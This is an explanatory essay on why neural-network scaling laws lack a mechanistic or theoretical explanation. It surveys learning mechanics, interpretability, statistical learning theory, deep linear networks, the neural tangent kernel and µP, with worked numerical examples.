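# Toward a theory of neural networks: the research programmes, and why scaling laws still lack a mechanistic explanation

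## What is a neural network, and what would a theory of it have to explain?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. N stands for the number of parameters. Engineers start with random values and run an automatic procedure, called training, that changes them little by little until the function does something useful, such as labelling photographs or continuing a sentence. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks, and the large ones have hundreds of billions of parameters.

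Engineers know the training procedure completely, because they wrote it. But the field lacks an accepted theory that derives from the procedure and the data what the trained network has learned, or how well it will perform. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a 2026 review, reports that the understanding of how large networks learn, form representations and generalise is still incomplete.

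### From input to prediction

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the full set of parameters. It computes its output in steps called layers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, defines a layer as the map x ↦ σ(Wx + b), which multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a table of weights W, adds a second list b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each resulting number. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. A layer that turns three numbers into two has six numbers in W and two in b, so eight parameters. Each of its two outputs is a neuron. A layer's width is its number of neurons, and a network's depth is its number of layers. Without σ, a hundred layers would be equivalent to one, and the network could represent only linear relationships.

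Activations are the values that the layers compute on the way from input to output. The network computes new activations for every input, while its parameters stay fixed once training ends. A layer with 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 activations, which we can picture as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space called the activation space.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the next token. Most language models are transformers, which alternate layers like the one above with attention layers, which mix information across positions in the text. At the end, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. With a vocabulary of three tokens scored 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities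 would be about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%.

The penalty for a prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.41 nats if the 66.5% token comes next and 2.41 nats if the 9% token does. (Dividing nats by 0.693 gives bits.) The average penalty over many tokens is called the cross-entropy, or the loss. Researchers measure it on text kept out of training, because a model could score well on its training text by memorising it.

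### How training works

Training needs to know which way to push each parameter. The gradient supplies this: it is a list with one number per parameter, giving how steeply the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, t counts the steps, and η is the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. For example, if a single parameter θ starts at 0 with loss (θ − 3)² and η = 0.1, the gradient is −6, so θ moves to 0.6. The gradient there is −4.8, so θ moves to 1.08, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Training a language model applies this calculation to billions of parameters at once, except that each step uses a small random batch of the data, and most optimisers adjust the step size separately for each parameter. D is the number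 of tokens in the training data.

The one-parameter loss is a bowl with one bottom. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) instead describes a network's loss as a landscape full of local minima, flat plateaus and saddle points (places that slope up in some directions and down in others). A simple downhill method mostly doesn't get stuck there, although classical reasoning strongly suggests it should. There are only partial explanations for this.

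Training can also lower the loss in two different ways. In the kernel regime, or lazy regime, the internal representations hardly change, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. In the feature-learning regime, or rich regime, the representations change to fit the task. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, illustrate the difference by training a small network with 200 hidden neurons to imitate a target network with three. When they multiply the 200-neuron network's output by 30, its weights barely move, even though the loss drops. When they multiply the output by 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the target's directions. The kernel regime is much easier to calculate with, but a network in it learns no new features, and feature learning is a large part of what people want explained.

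### Power laws and the floor under the loss

Even a perfect language model would have a loss above zero. After "my favourite colour is", several words are possible, and no amount of data would make the writer's choice certain. The loss of a perfect model is called the irreducible loss, and any loss above that is the reducible loss. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) uses information theory to interpret the irreducible loss as the entropy of the text and the reducible loss as the divergence between the true distribution of text and the model's.

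The best-measured regularity in the field concerns the reducible part, which falls roughly as a power of the model's size:

L(N) = E + A / N^α_N

E is the irreducible loss, A is the coefficient, and α_N is the exponent for the number of parameters. A similar formula holds for the amount of data, with its own coefficient and an exponent α_D. Researchers can measure α_D most cleanly in the data-limited regime, where the model is large enough and trains for long enough that only the amount of data limits how low the loss can go. A scaling law is a formula of this kind whose constants researchers fit to measured losses.

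Moving E to the left and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α_N log N, so plotting log(L − E) against log N gives a straight line with slope −α_N. In an invented example, E = 2.0, A = 102.4 and α_N = 0.301.

| Parameters N | Loss L | Reducible loss L − E | log₁₀ of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.204 |
| 10 million | 2.8 | 0.8 | −0.097 |
| 100 million | 2.4 | 0.4 | −0.398 |
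| 1 billion | 2.2 | 0.2 | −0.699 |

Each tenfold increase in N halves the reducible loss, so the last column drops by 0.301 every time. The total loss falls by 0.8, then 0.4, then 0.2, and its curve flattens on logarithmic axes. Scaling is expensive because each halving of the reducible loss requires ten times as many parameters as the one before.

The line is straight only if the estimate of the floor, E, is right. If someone guesses E = 1.9 instead of 2.0, the reducible losses become 1.7, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, the line bends, and its slope over the last step is 0.22 instead of 0.30. Nobody can measure the floor for real text, so researchers extrapolate it from the losses of existing models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a working value of 0.593 bits per byte of text, while the best model in its comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached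 a loss of 0.638.

### Features, circuits and superposition

The loss is one number for the whole network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look inside a trained network and try to reverse-engineer it into understandable parts. Their basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "mentions a dog". They usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, and the further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

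Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first, any function of the input, seemed too loose because it would include mixtures like "cat plus car". The second allowed only properties that humans understand, which seemed too strict because a network might discover something in chemistry that humans have not. They leaned towards the third, a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, but admitted that this is slightly circular. Four years later, Simon and colleagues still list the definition as an open problem.

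A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. Some researchers go further and suppose that a model's whole performance divides into discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not.

Ideally, each neuron would represent one feature, but this seems to be rare in language models. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues observed this in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in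 opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

Overlapping features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and Levine calculates that when two neighbouring features are both fully active, reading off the first gives 1.31 instead of 1. When only one is active, its neighbour gives a false reading of 0.31. A ReLU with a suitable offset can remove the small false readings, although it also shrinks the true ones. If features are seldom active together, being able to represent more of them is worth the interference. Two dimensions leave unusually little room, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a layer with thousands of neurons can represent a great many features.

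Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It is still unclear whether the entries in that dictionary are the features the model uses or just a convenient set of coordinates for describing its activations.

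### The puzzle

Researchers already know the equations that govern a neural network's training, and they can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step. In most sciences of complex systems, they have to infer the equations from partial observations. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, since nothing is hidden. The enormous number of parameters all influence one another nonlinearly, and the training data have also been hard to describe simply. Even a complete recording of a training run, including the loss at every step, would not explain why each tenfold increase in parameters reduces the loss by the same proportion.

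It helps to separate three kinds of knowledge that people tend to run together when they say that they "understand" a network.

The scaling law is an empirical law, which means it is a formula that fits measurements. It can be accurate and useful without anyone knowing where it comes from. Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why the loss falls as a power law. Zhao likewise warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism.

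A theory derives the formula from something else. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer such a derivation for the data-limited regime. They measure how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how fast uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context gets longer. They calculate α_D from these two properties, with no free parameters, and report a close match to experiments on two datasets. The derivation does not identify any particular part inside the network.

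A mechanistic account identifies a network's parts and shows how they produce the measured behaviour. The standard example is a small transformer that learns to add whole numbers modulo a fixed number, the way hours add on a clock face. Researchers examined its internals and found that it represents the numbers as angles and combines the angles. This explains how the network adds, but the researchers did not derive in advance that training would produce this method. For the wider family of such networks, Levine notes that people still discover only afterwards which of the available mathematical building blocks training selects. Evidently, a theory and a mechanistic account can each exist without the other.

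Simon and colleagues draw a comparison with the history of astronomy. Kepler found from observations that a planet's year grows as the 3/2 power of its distance from the Sun, and about seventy years later Newton derived that exponent from gravitation. By this comparison, scaling laws, which are also power laws, have been observed but not yet derived. But Kepler's exponent holds for every planet, and Lavie and colleagues caution that scaling exponents need not be universal. They can depend on whether the network is in the feature-learning regime and on how engineers preprocess the data, and even the form of the curve may be an artefact of overly constrained fits. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) hypothesises instead that, within a broad class of systems, changes of data and architecture alter only the coefficients and leave the exponents fixed, which would make the comparison closer. The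 comparison also fails because Newton had to discover the law of force, whereas the rule that governs training, gradient descent, is already known. The missing part is a derivation of the scaling laws from that rule.

Simon and colleagues propose the name "learning mechanics" for a mathematical, predictive theory of training. They want it to cover the training process, the internal representations and final weights, and the performance, but they do not want it to predict everything. A theory that predicted each of a hundred billion final weights would give us about as much understanding as the training run itself.

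The theory should predict, from the architecture, the data and the learning rate, how the loss falls during training and what the network learns first. Researchers can already do this for deep linear networks, which are networks with σ removed, under some simplifying assumptions. Under those assumptions, the network learns stronger correlations between input and output before weaker ones.

A theory should also predict which features and circuits form in the network's internal representations. Several different algorithms can fit the same training data equally well, so a theory could predict the loss exactly without predicting which algorithm the network learns.

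A theory should predict a model's final performance, measured as its loss on new text, before anyone trains the model. To do this, it must predict the coefficients and the exponents α_N and α_D. Simon and colleagues call predicting the exponents quantitatively a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws. They judge that no framework yet passes this test robustly across realistic settings, though they consider the work of Cagnetta and colleagues a step in that direction.

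## Who is trying to build a theory, and do they want the same thing?

Simon and colleagues treat predicting scaling exponents as a decisive test, but not everyone working on a theory of neural networks would choose it. A statistician may want a guarantee that a network won't do much worse on new data than on its training data, while an interpretability researcher may want to know which algorithm a particular model uses to add two numbers. Either could succeed completely without anyone deriving a scaling law.

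### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues published the most explicit attempt to say what a theory should look like. The paper grew out of a week-long retreat where they discussed their research. The name "learning mechanics" predates the paper, since *A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics* was already online in September 2025.

Mechanics studies how forces move objects. In the analogy, a network's parameters are the position of the object and the gradient is the force, which moves the object until it settles in a low part of the loss landscape. Simon and colleagues give five reasons to think that a mathematical theory of this motion is emerging:

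1. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, including deep linear networks.
2. Networks often become easier to describe as their width or depth goes to infinity. Physicists likewise derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles, and it works for a real container of gas.
3. Some measurements of whole networks obey simple equations, of which scaling laws are the best-known example.
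4. Researchers have worked out how some hyperparameters (the settings that engineers choose before training) depend on one another. For example, doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples per step often leaves the course of training nearly unchanged, provided the network sees the same number of examples overall.
5. Different networks often end up alike. Two image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

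This list is decent evidence that people can calculate parts of deep learning. It is weaker evidence that the finished theory will resemble mechanics, because the team picked approaches that already did. In an interview with Imbue, a company that supported the research, Kunin said that the list was not a comprehensive review and that its approaches all had a physics-inspired flavour. Simon recalled that it began as advice for young researchers. The similarity between networks is also something for a theory to explain, and it doesn't show that an explanation is close. Simon and colleagues note that how similar two networks' representations appear depends on how one measures similarity.

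They also list seven properties the theory should have. Among other things, it should be fundamental, meaning it starts from the training procedure and eventually derives any assumptions it makes about the weights. It should be mathematical and predictive, with experiments to check each major claim, and comprehensive, describing training and its results in a single picture. It should be useful, for instance by reducing the trial and error in choosing hyperparameters. It should also be intuitive. Rahimi had made a similar plea years earlier in *Response to Yann LeCun*, asking for simple experiments and simple theorems and saying that maths for its own sake wouldn't help.

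Finally, the theory should be humble, meaning explicit about where it fails. Simon and colleagues expect it to break down for many small or handcrafted networks. That is reasonable, but small networks are also the easiest to test a theory on. Unless theorists state the limits in advance, they could dismiss almost any contradictory result as a special case.

### The other programmes

Simon and colleagues think that researchers taking other approaches are all either already looking for a mechanics of learning or would benefit from one. This generous description makes the researchers' aims sound more alike than they are.

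| Programme | What it studies | Main tools | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical learning theory | The set of functions that a training procedure could produce | Measures of complexity, proofs | A guaranteed limit on the gap between training loss and loss on new data |
| Information-theoretic view | The information that a network keeps from its data | Entropy, compression | An account of what a network keeps, what it discards and why its predictions are good |
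| Physics of learning | The typical behaviour of large networks | Infinite-size limits, solvable models | Formulas that match measured averages |
| Learning mechanics | The training process and its aggregate results | Mostly the physicists' tools, plus laws found by experiment | Predictions of loss, representations and weight statistics from the training set-up |
| Singular learning theory | The geometry of the parameter settings with low loss | Bayesian statistics, geometry | A link from that geometry to generalisation and to the stages of training |
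| Mechanistic interpretability | A particular trained network | Reverse-engineering of weights and activations | Features and circuits that explain a behaviour, or let someone change it |

The physics tradition is the closest relative of learning mechanics, and its best-known long treatment is the book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021). The book opens with the steam engine, which engineers built before anyone had a theory of heat. Thermodynamics first described the engine's large-scale behaviour, and statistical mechanics later derived that behaviour from the motion of particles. The hope is to derive the behaviour of networks in the same way from their individual components, which are just as simple.

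The book by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin starts from infinitely wide networks, whose outputs before training follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021), an essay on the same approach, acknowledges that this limit is of little use on its own, because the neurons stop interacting. The book therefore adds corrections that grow with the ratio of depth to width. A network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons has a ratio of 0.01, so it stays close to the infinite-width description, while a deeper or narrower one departs further from it and learns features. The calculations cover plain layered networks, and extending them to transformers remains an open problem.

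Other physicists want to explain more than averages. In *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language*, Ringel (2025) lists three puzzles: why optimisation is fairly easy, why networks with more parameters than data generalise, and which features of the data they use. Interpretability researchers are also trying to answer the third.

In the information-theoretic view, learning is compression of a dataset into the network's parameters or internal representations. Simon and colleagues think something like this is probably right, but object that the view doesn't yet specify how training carries out the compression.

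Singular learning theory starts from the fact that many different parameter settings can produce the same function. Its supporters are dismissive of older work, and *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* argues that classical learning theory has the wrong assumptions, limits, metrics and objectives. A difficulty for singular learning theory is that its main results concern Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible parameter settings, whereas gradient descent follows one path through them.

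Mechanistic interpretability researchers are split over how much theory the field needs. Simon and colleagues describe an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions. The pragmatic camp could count it as a success if a researcher can stop an unwanted behaviour by changing one direction in a model's activations, even if nobody knows how that direction formed.

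Some researchers have also tried to unify several of these programmes. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from parameter symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that leave the network's function the same, such as swapping two neurons in a layer along with their connections.

If two neurons have identical weights, gradient descent changes both in the same way, so they stay identical and the network behaves like a smaller one. Once they separate, which physicists would call symmetry breaking, they can learn different things. Ziyin and colleagues hypothesise that symmetry breaking and its reversal mainly determine when a network learns, how complex it becomes and how its layers organise information. They trained a small network from tiny initial weights to imitate another network, and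 its loss fell fastest around the times when neurons separated. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish which causes which, since neurons that start out nearly identical have to separate for the network to learn anything complicated.

The 2025 survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* also proposes symmetry as a foundation for theory, partly because a network's parameter count overstates how many functions it can represent. Others have tried category theory, the mathematics of how structures compose, as a common language for architectures. However, describing how a network is assembled does not establish how training will change it.

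### Guarantees or typical behaviour

Statistical learning theory was the dominant framework from the mid-1980s, and its central result was the generalisation bound. Roughly, a bound implies that if a procedure can produce only a fairly simple set of functions, its loss on new data will probably be close to its training loss. By the standard measures of complexity, a network with even 100,000 parameters was far too complex for the bound to be informative. Yet by the mid-2010s, networks with tens of millions of parameters were outperforming all other methods at recognising images.

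One 2016 experiment did much to end the hope of repairing these bounds, according to *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a blog post on the field's history with an admittedly exaggerated title. Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on images with random labels, so there was nothing to learn except the labels themselves. One network still reached 95.2% accuracy on its training images but could only guess on new ones. A guarantee that depends only on the network and the training procedure must also hold for random labels, so it can't ensure good performance on new data even when the labels are real.

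Physicists and supporters of learning mechanics stopped seeking guarantees. They try instead to predict the typical loss for a given kind of data, and they accept unproven approximations if experiments support them. This has worked better, but a formula could predict a model's average loss to three decimal places without identifying the one input in a million on which the model fails badly. Anyone who has to certify a model as safe therefore still has a reason to want guarantees, even though the classical way of obtaining them failed.

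### Aggregates or named parts

Simon and colleagues suggest that learning mechanics should be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology. Interpretability researchers usually treat features as directions and assume that features and circuits sit in particular parts of the network, that each matters for only a small fraction of inputs, and that complicated computations are built from simpler ones. A theory of training could, in principle, derive when each assumption holds. It could also explain how circuits form, much as evolution explains why organisms have the organs they do.

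So far, though, interpretability has mostly helped theory, rather than the reverse. For example, interpretability researchers found that networks use angles to do modular arithmetic, and theorists then built models of why training leads to that method. When Simon and colleagues discuss what theory offers interpretability, they write mainly about what it can do in future.

*Quick Paper Review*, a critical blog post about their paper, makes the more basic complaint that learning mechanics is much less ambitious than interpretability. The post argues that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms a particular network has learned and no rigorous tool for auditing a network, and that even complete success would fall short of a scientific theory of deep learning.

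The disagreement is partly about the word "theory" in the title, because Simon and colleagues also say that one level of description won't be enough. The more interesting question is whether interpretability needs the physics first. Simon told Imbue that explaining cognition from quantum physics alone would be very difficult, but that explaining why neurons fire without atomic physics would be impossible. It isn't obvious that this comparison carries over to interpretability, since researchers worked out the modular-addition network without a theory of its training. The reviewer also argues that the toy models of superposition, which use fairly simple mathematics, have been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because they led to versions of the sparse autoencoder that at least one leading AI company uses in production.

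### The learner or the data

Some people think that learning mechanics studies the wrong object. A commenter on the review argued that deep learning theory has become fairly sophisticated, so its failure to explain much about the best language models suggests that the missing complexity is in the data. For example, writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but it isn't clear how we could calculate that similarity from the tasks' loss functions alone.

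The reviewer didn't accept the inference, arguing that the random-label experiment had already shown in 2016, without ten more years of difficult theory, that an explanation of generalisation must refer to what the network is learning. The reviewer added that data explains nothing without a learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of text. And if theories of learning have been of little practical use, the reviewer saw no reason to expect a theory of data to be more useful.

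Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs both, which is surely right but doesn't settle which to study first. The rock example shows that having a learner matters, but not that the differences between good learners matter much. Different image generators produce near-identical pictures, which suggests that sometimes those differences don't. So for scaling laws, it makes sense to try to derive the exponents from data, as Cagnetta and colleagues do for α_D, and then check how much they change with the network.

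### Is a theory possible at all?

Competent people have worked on a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that the success of deep learning is recent, that far more researchers now work on it, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. This reply is partly convincing, because many of the regularities a theory should explain only became visible when companies trained very large models. It is weakened by how little the past decades of work left to build on.

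The best evidence that they did comes from the critic, who published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* three days after the review. The critic had credited the field's clearest practical success, the maximal update parameterisation (µP), to the genius of one mathematician, Greg Yang. µP is a set of rules for adjusting a network's initial weights and learning rate to its width, so that engineers can find good settings on a small network and reuse them on a large one. After rereading the literature, the critic found that Yang had drawn on Radford Neal's 1994 analysis of infinitely wide networks with random weights, and on the work of later researchers who followed signals through deep networks and found a limit in which features change. The critic now accepts that at least one tradition has made cumulative progress and confirmed predictions, but still considers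 it far from established that a theory will explain generalisation or which features a network learns.

µP also matters for the objection that theorists study toys too primitive to explain language models. Simon and colleagues reply that "local theories" of individual pieces can be useful long before anyone explains a whole model. In the Imbue interview, Simon said that engineers used the transfer of settings a great deal around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The reviewer had heard from engineers that academic theories had not been useful for large language models, and pointed out that a simple toy model, or plain experiment, is enough to derive µP. Neither claim about usage comes with data. Simon and colleagues also admit that the theory behind µP describes very wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works at realistic widths. It is fair to conclude that theory produced a useful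 method, but not that engineers couldn't have found it otherwise.

In the comments under the post about the 2016 experiment, one reader defended the toys by comparing them to physics before the Second World War. Each technique available then explained only a tiny fraction of the Sun, yet those techniques led to modern physics. The author replied that physicists of that period already knew what the Sun was made of, how it produced energy, and how the mass, brightness and temperature of stars were related. Deep learning has something like those relationships in its scaling laws, but only a rudimentary account of how gradient descent produces capable systems, which would be the counterpart to the Sun's composition and energy source. This seems the more accurate use of the comparison, though it leaves room for the toys to lead somewhere. The author favours more research on theory, provided that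 it offers a new insight or interesting experimental results.

Another objection is that people care about what a model does, and a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to show it. Simon and colleagues would add a third level, a psychology of models that studies their capabilities, personality and goals. Interpretability sits between this psychology and learning mechanics. If that is the route from theory to behaviour, it depends on theory helping interpretability, which it hasn't done much yet.

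The last objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI, and that people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI. The reviewer found this their weakest answer, mainly because of doubts about how useful the theory is now. Fast progress in AI could also prove the prediction about breakthroughs wrong. The argument from oversight is stronger, but it is a reason to want an understandable theory whether people or AI systems produce it. It would also be a reason to ask an AI system to derive the scaling exponents, if the system could do so in a form that people could follow and check.

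## How much of training can already be calculated?

Predicting a scaling exponent from first principles requires calculating a trained network's loss from its training rule. Nobody can do this for a language model, but theorists can do it for some simplified networks. For realistic networks, they can calculate a few things about training, such as how the learning rate should change as the network gets wider.

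### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network (one without σ) with one hidden layer computes y = W₂W₁x, which a single table of weights could also represent. The hidden layer still changes how the network learns, because the gradient for each table of weights depends on the other table. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out the resulting learning dynamics.

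They used the squared error as the loss and assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Training then depends on the data only through the table of correlations between inputs and outputs. Linear algebra splits this table into modes. Each mode pairs one pattern in the inputs with one pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together. In a dataset of living things, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

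Let a be the weight from a mode's input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the weight from there to its output pattern. The product u = ab is the strength that the network has learned so far, and learning is complete when u = s. If the steps are small and the modes start out without interfering with one another, gradient descent gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other one. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b are equal, which is a reasonable approximation when both start small, then a² + b² = 2u and

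τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the equation for a population growing in a limited space. Growth is slow while u is tiny, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. Integrating it gives the time that u takes to grow from its starting value u₀:

t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

Suppose two modes have strengths 4 and 1, and both start at u₀ = 0.001. The strong mode is half-learned (u = 2) at t = (τ/8) ln 3999, or about 1.04τ, and the weak mode (u = 0.5) at t = (τ/2) ln 999, or about 3.45τ.

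| Time | u of the strong mode (target 4) | u of the weak mode (target 1) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 17.0 |
| 1τ | 1.71 | 0.007 | 6.2 |
| 1.5τ | 3.90 | 0.020 | 0.97 |
| 2τ | 4.00 | 0.052 | 0.90 |
| 3τ | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 4τ | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

The error falls steeply, almost stops falling, and then falls again. Someone watching only the error at 1.5τ might conclude that training had finished, although the weak mode was still growing exponentially. Smaller starting weights make the steps more distinct. With u₀ at one millionth, the two modes are now half learned at 1.90τ and 6.91τ.

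The network learns modes in order of strength because it has a hidden layer. Without one, the equation would be τ du/dt = s − u, and every mode would be half-learned at about 0.69τ, whatever its strength.

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on an artificial dataset of 32 items with 1,000 properties each. They generated the properties from a branching tree, so items on nearby branches had more in common. A linear network with small random starting weights followed the calculated curves closely, with some delay because its modes did interfere with one another. A network with a nonlinear σ behaved similarly. Saxe and colleagues warned that the similarity probably depends on the problem, and that the formula should stop being accurate once a nonlinear network's weights grow large enough for the nonlinearity to matter.

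They also extended the equation to deeper networks. With L tables of weights, it becomes τ du/dt = L u^(2−2/L) (s − u). They calculated that with the best learning rate for each depth, the number of training steps stays finite even at infinite depth, provided the layers start in a suitable arrangement. When they trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers on images of handwritten digits, the number of steps did level off as the depth grew.

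The qualitative lesson seems to carry over to nonlinear networks better than the formula does. Simon and colleagues note that these networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. *Neural networks* (2023) describes work in which deep linear networks reproduced, at least qualitatively, several stages in how children's concepts develop. But a deep linear network can learn only a linear relationship between input and output, so its final performance on images or text would be poor, however well we can calculate it.

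### The neural tangent kernel

Instead of making the network linear in its input, we can make it linear in its parameters. Take any network f(x; θ) with random initial parameters θ₀. If training changes the parameters only slightly, a first-order approximation is enough:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f lists how much the output changes when each parameter increases slightly. The right-hand side can be a very complicated function of x, but it only multiplies the parameters by coefficients and adds the results, as in ordinary linear regression.

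Now suppose that gradient descent takes one step on a single example x′, where the network's output is too high by an amount e. The parameters move by −ηe∇f(x′; θ₀), so the output for any other input x changes by −ηeK(x, x′), with

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel, K, measures how much training on one input changes the prediction for another input, x. If K = 2, the learning rate η is 0.1 and the error e on the training input is 0.5, the prediction for x goes down by 0.1.

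With many training examples, the values of K for all pairs form a table, and the eigenvectors of this table are patterns of error that shrink independently. A pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt). Suppose there are two training images, and K is 2 for each image with itself and 1 between them. The eigenvalues are 3 and 1, so the part of the error that the two images share shrinks three times as fast as the part in which they differ. Each pattern shrinks at a constant rate from the first step, without the slow start seen in a deep linear network.

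So for squared error and small steps, theorists can write down the entire course of training and the final function, which is the solution of kernel ridge regression, a classical statistical method. They can also show how the architecture biases the network towards some functions, because the architecture determines the kernel K. If they know the structure of the inputs, they can accurately predict the average error on new data for any target function and derive power-law loss curves from the eigenvalues of K.

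These results hold only if K stays constant throughout training, so the features ∇f(x; θ₀) come from the random initial weights and never adapt to the task. Zhao therefore treats them as possible explanations of why very wide networks converge, but not of feature learning. The results also tend to overestimate how much data a real network needs.

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) measures how much worse a model predicts when its features are fixed. The researchers generated a task from a random network with 150 inputs and 75 hidden neurons, and compared two models on it. The first was a network of the same shape that could adjust all its weights. The second had 33,750 fixed random features, about three times the first model's parameter count, and could adjust only its output weights. The first model predicted better. However, the researchers started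 it close to the right answer to find the lowest achievable error, so the comparison does not show that ordinary training would do as well.

Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, in which engineers briefly train a finished language model on further examples, happens close to the kernel regime. That makes some sense, since a model that already has useful features may not need to change them much. The kernel approximation fails for the original training, which has to produce those features.

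### Why the output scale decides the regime

Since any network can end up in the kernel regime if it is wide enough, it may seem strange that wide networks learn features at all. The answer depends on how their output is scaled. Consider a network with n hidden neurons and the output

f(x) = c Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x)

where c is a fixed multiplier. At the start, the weights aᵢ have random signs, the terms mostly cancel, and the sum has a size of about √n. Choosing c = 1/√n therefore gives an initial output of about 1, whatever the width. This was the natural choice in early work on wide networks.

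During training, gradient descent moves every neuron in a direction that reduces the error, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. If each neuron's term changes by δ, the output changes by about cnδ, so changing the output by 1 requires each term to change by about 1/(cn). With c = 1/√n, that is 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 neurons and 0.001 for a million. As the width goes to infinity, the network can fit its data while its individual neurons hardly change. This is called the lazy regime.

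With c = 1/n, each term has to change by about 1 at every width, so the neurons' weights must change and the network learns features even in the infinite limit. The initial output shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider, but training can still make it grow. By the same argument, multiplying a finite network's output by a large number makes the network lazy, because a small change in the weights is then enough to fit the data.

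Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to how a material deforms. A small force deforms it linearly and leaves its atomic structure unchanged, while a larger force changes that structure.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

µP, the set of rules for reusing a small network's settings on a wider one, follows from a similar argument about sums. A neuron in a hidden layer adds up C inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Adam, a common optimiser, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η per step, however large the gradient is. The changes depend on the inputs themselves, so they reinforce one another, and one step changes the neuron's sum by an amount proportional to ηC. To keep this the same at every width, engineers should make η proportional to 1/C. A learning rate of 0.01 that works at width 256 would become 0.000625 at width 4,096, which is sixteen times as wide.

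Simon and colleagues describe a stronger result. However the initial weights and learning rates are scaled with width, if training neither explodes nor becomes trivial at infinite width, it leads to one of two kinds of limit. The features either stay frozen or evolve, as they do under µP.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports the experiment that made µP well known. It trained transformers of several widths on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, with many learning rates. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate decreased as the models got wider, so a rate tuned on a narrow model was too high for a wide one. Under µP, the best base rate (the rate engineers choose before dividing by the width factor) stayed nearly constant.

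Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, name several open language models whose published recipes include variants of µP. The evidence that commercial models use it is more circumstantial. Configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it was trained with µP, Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites one of the main µP papers.

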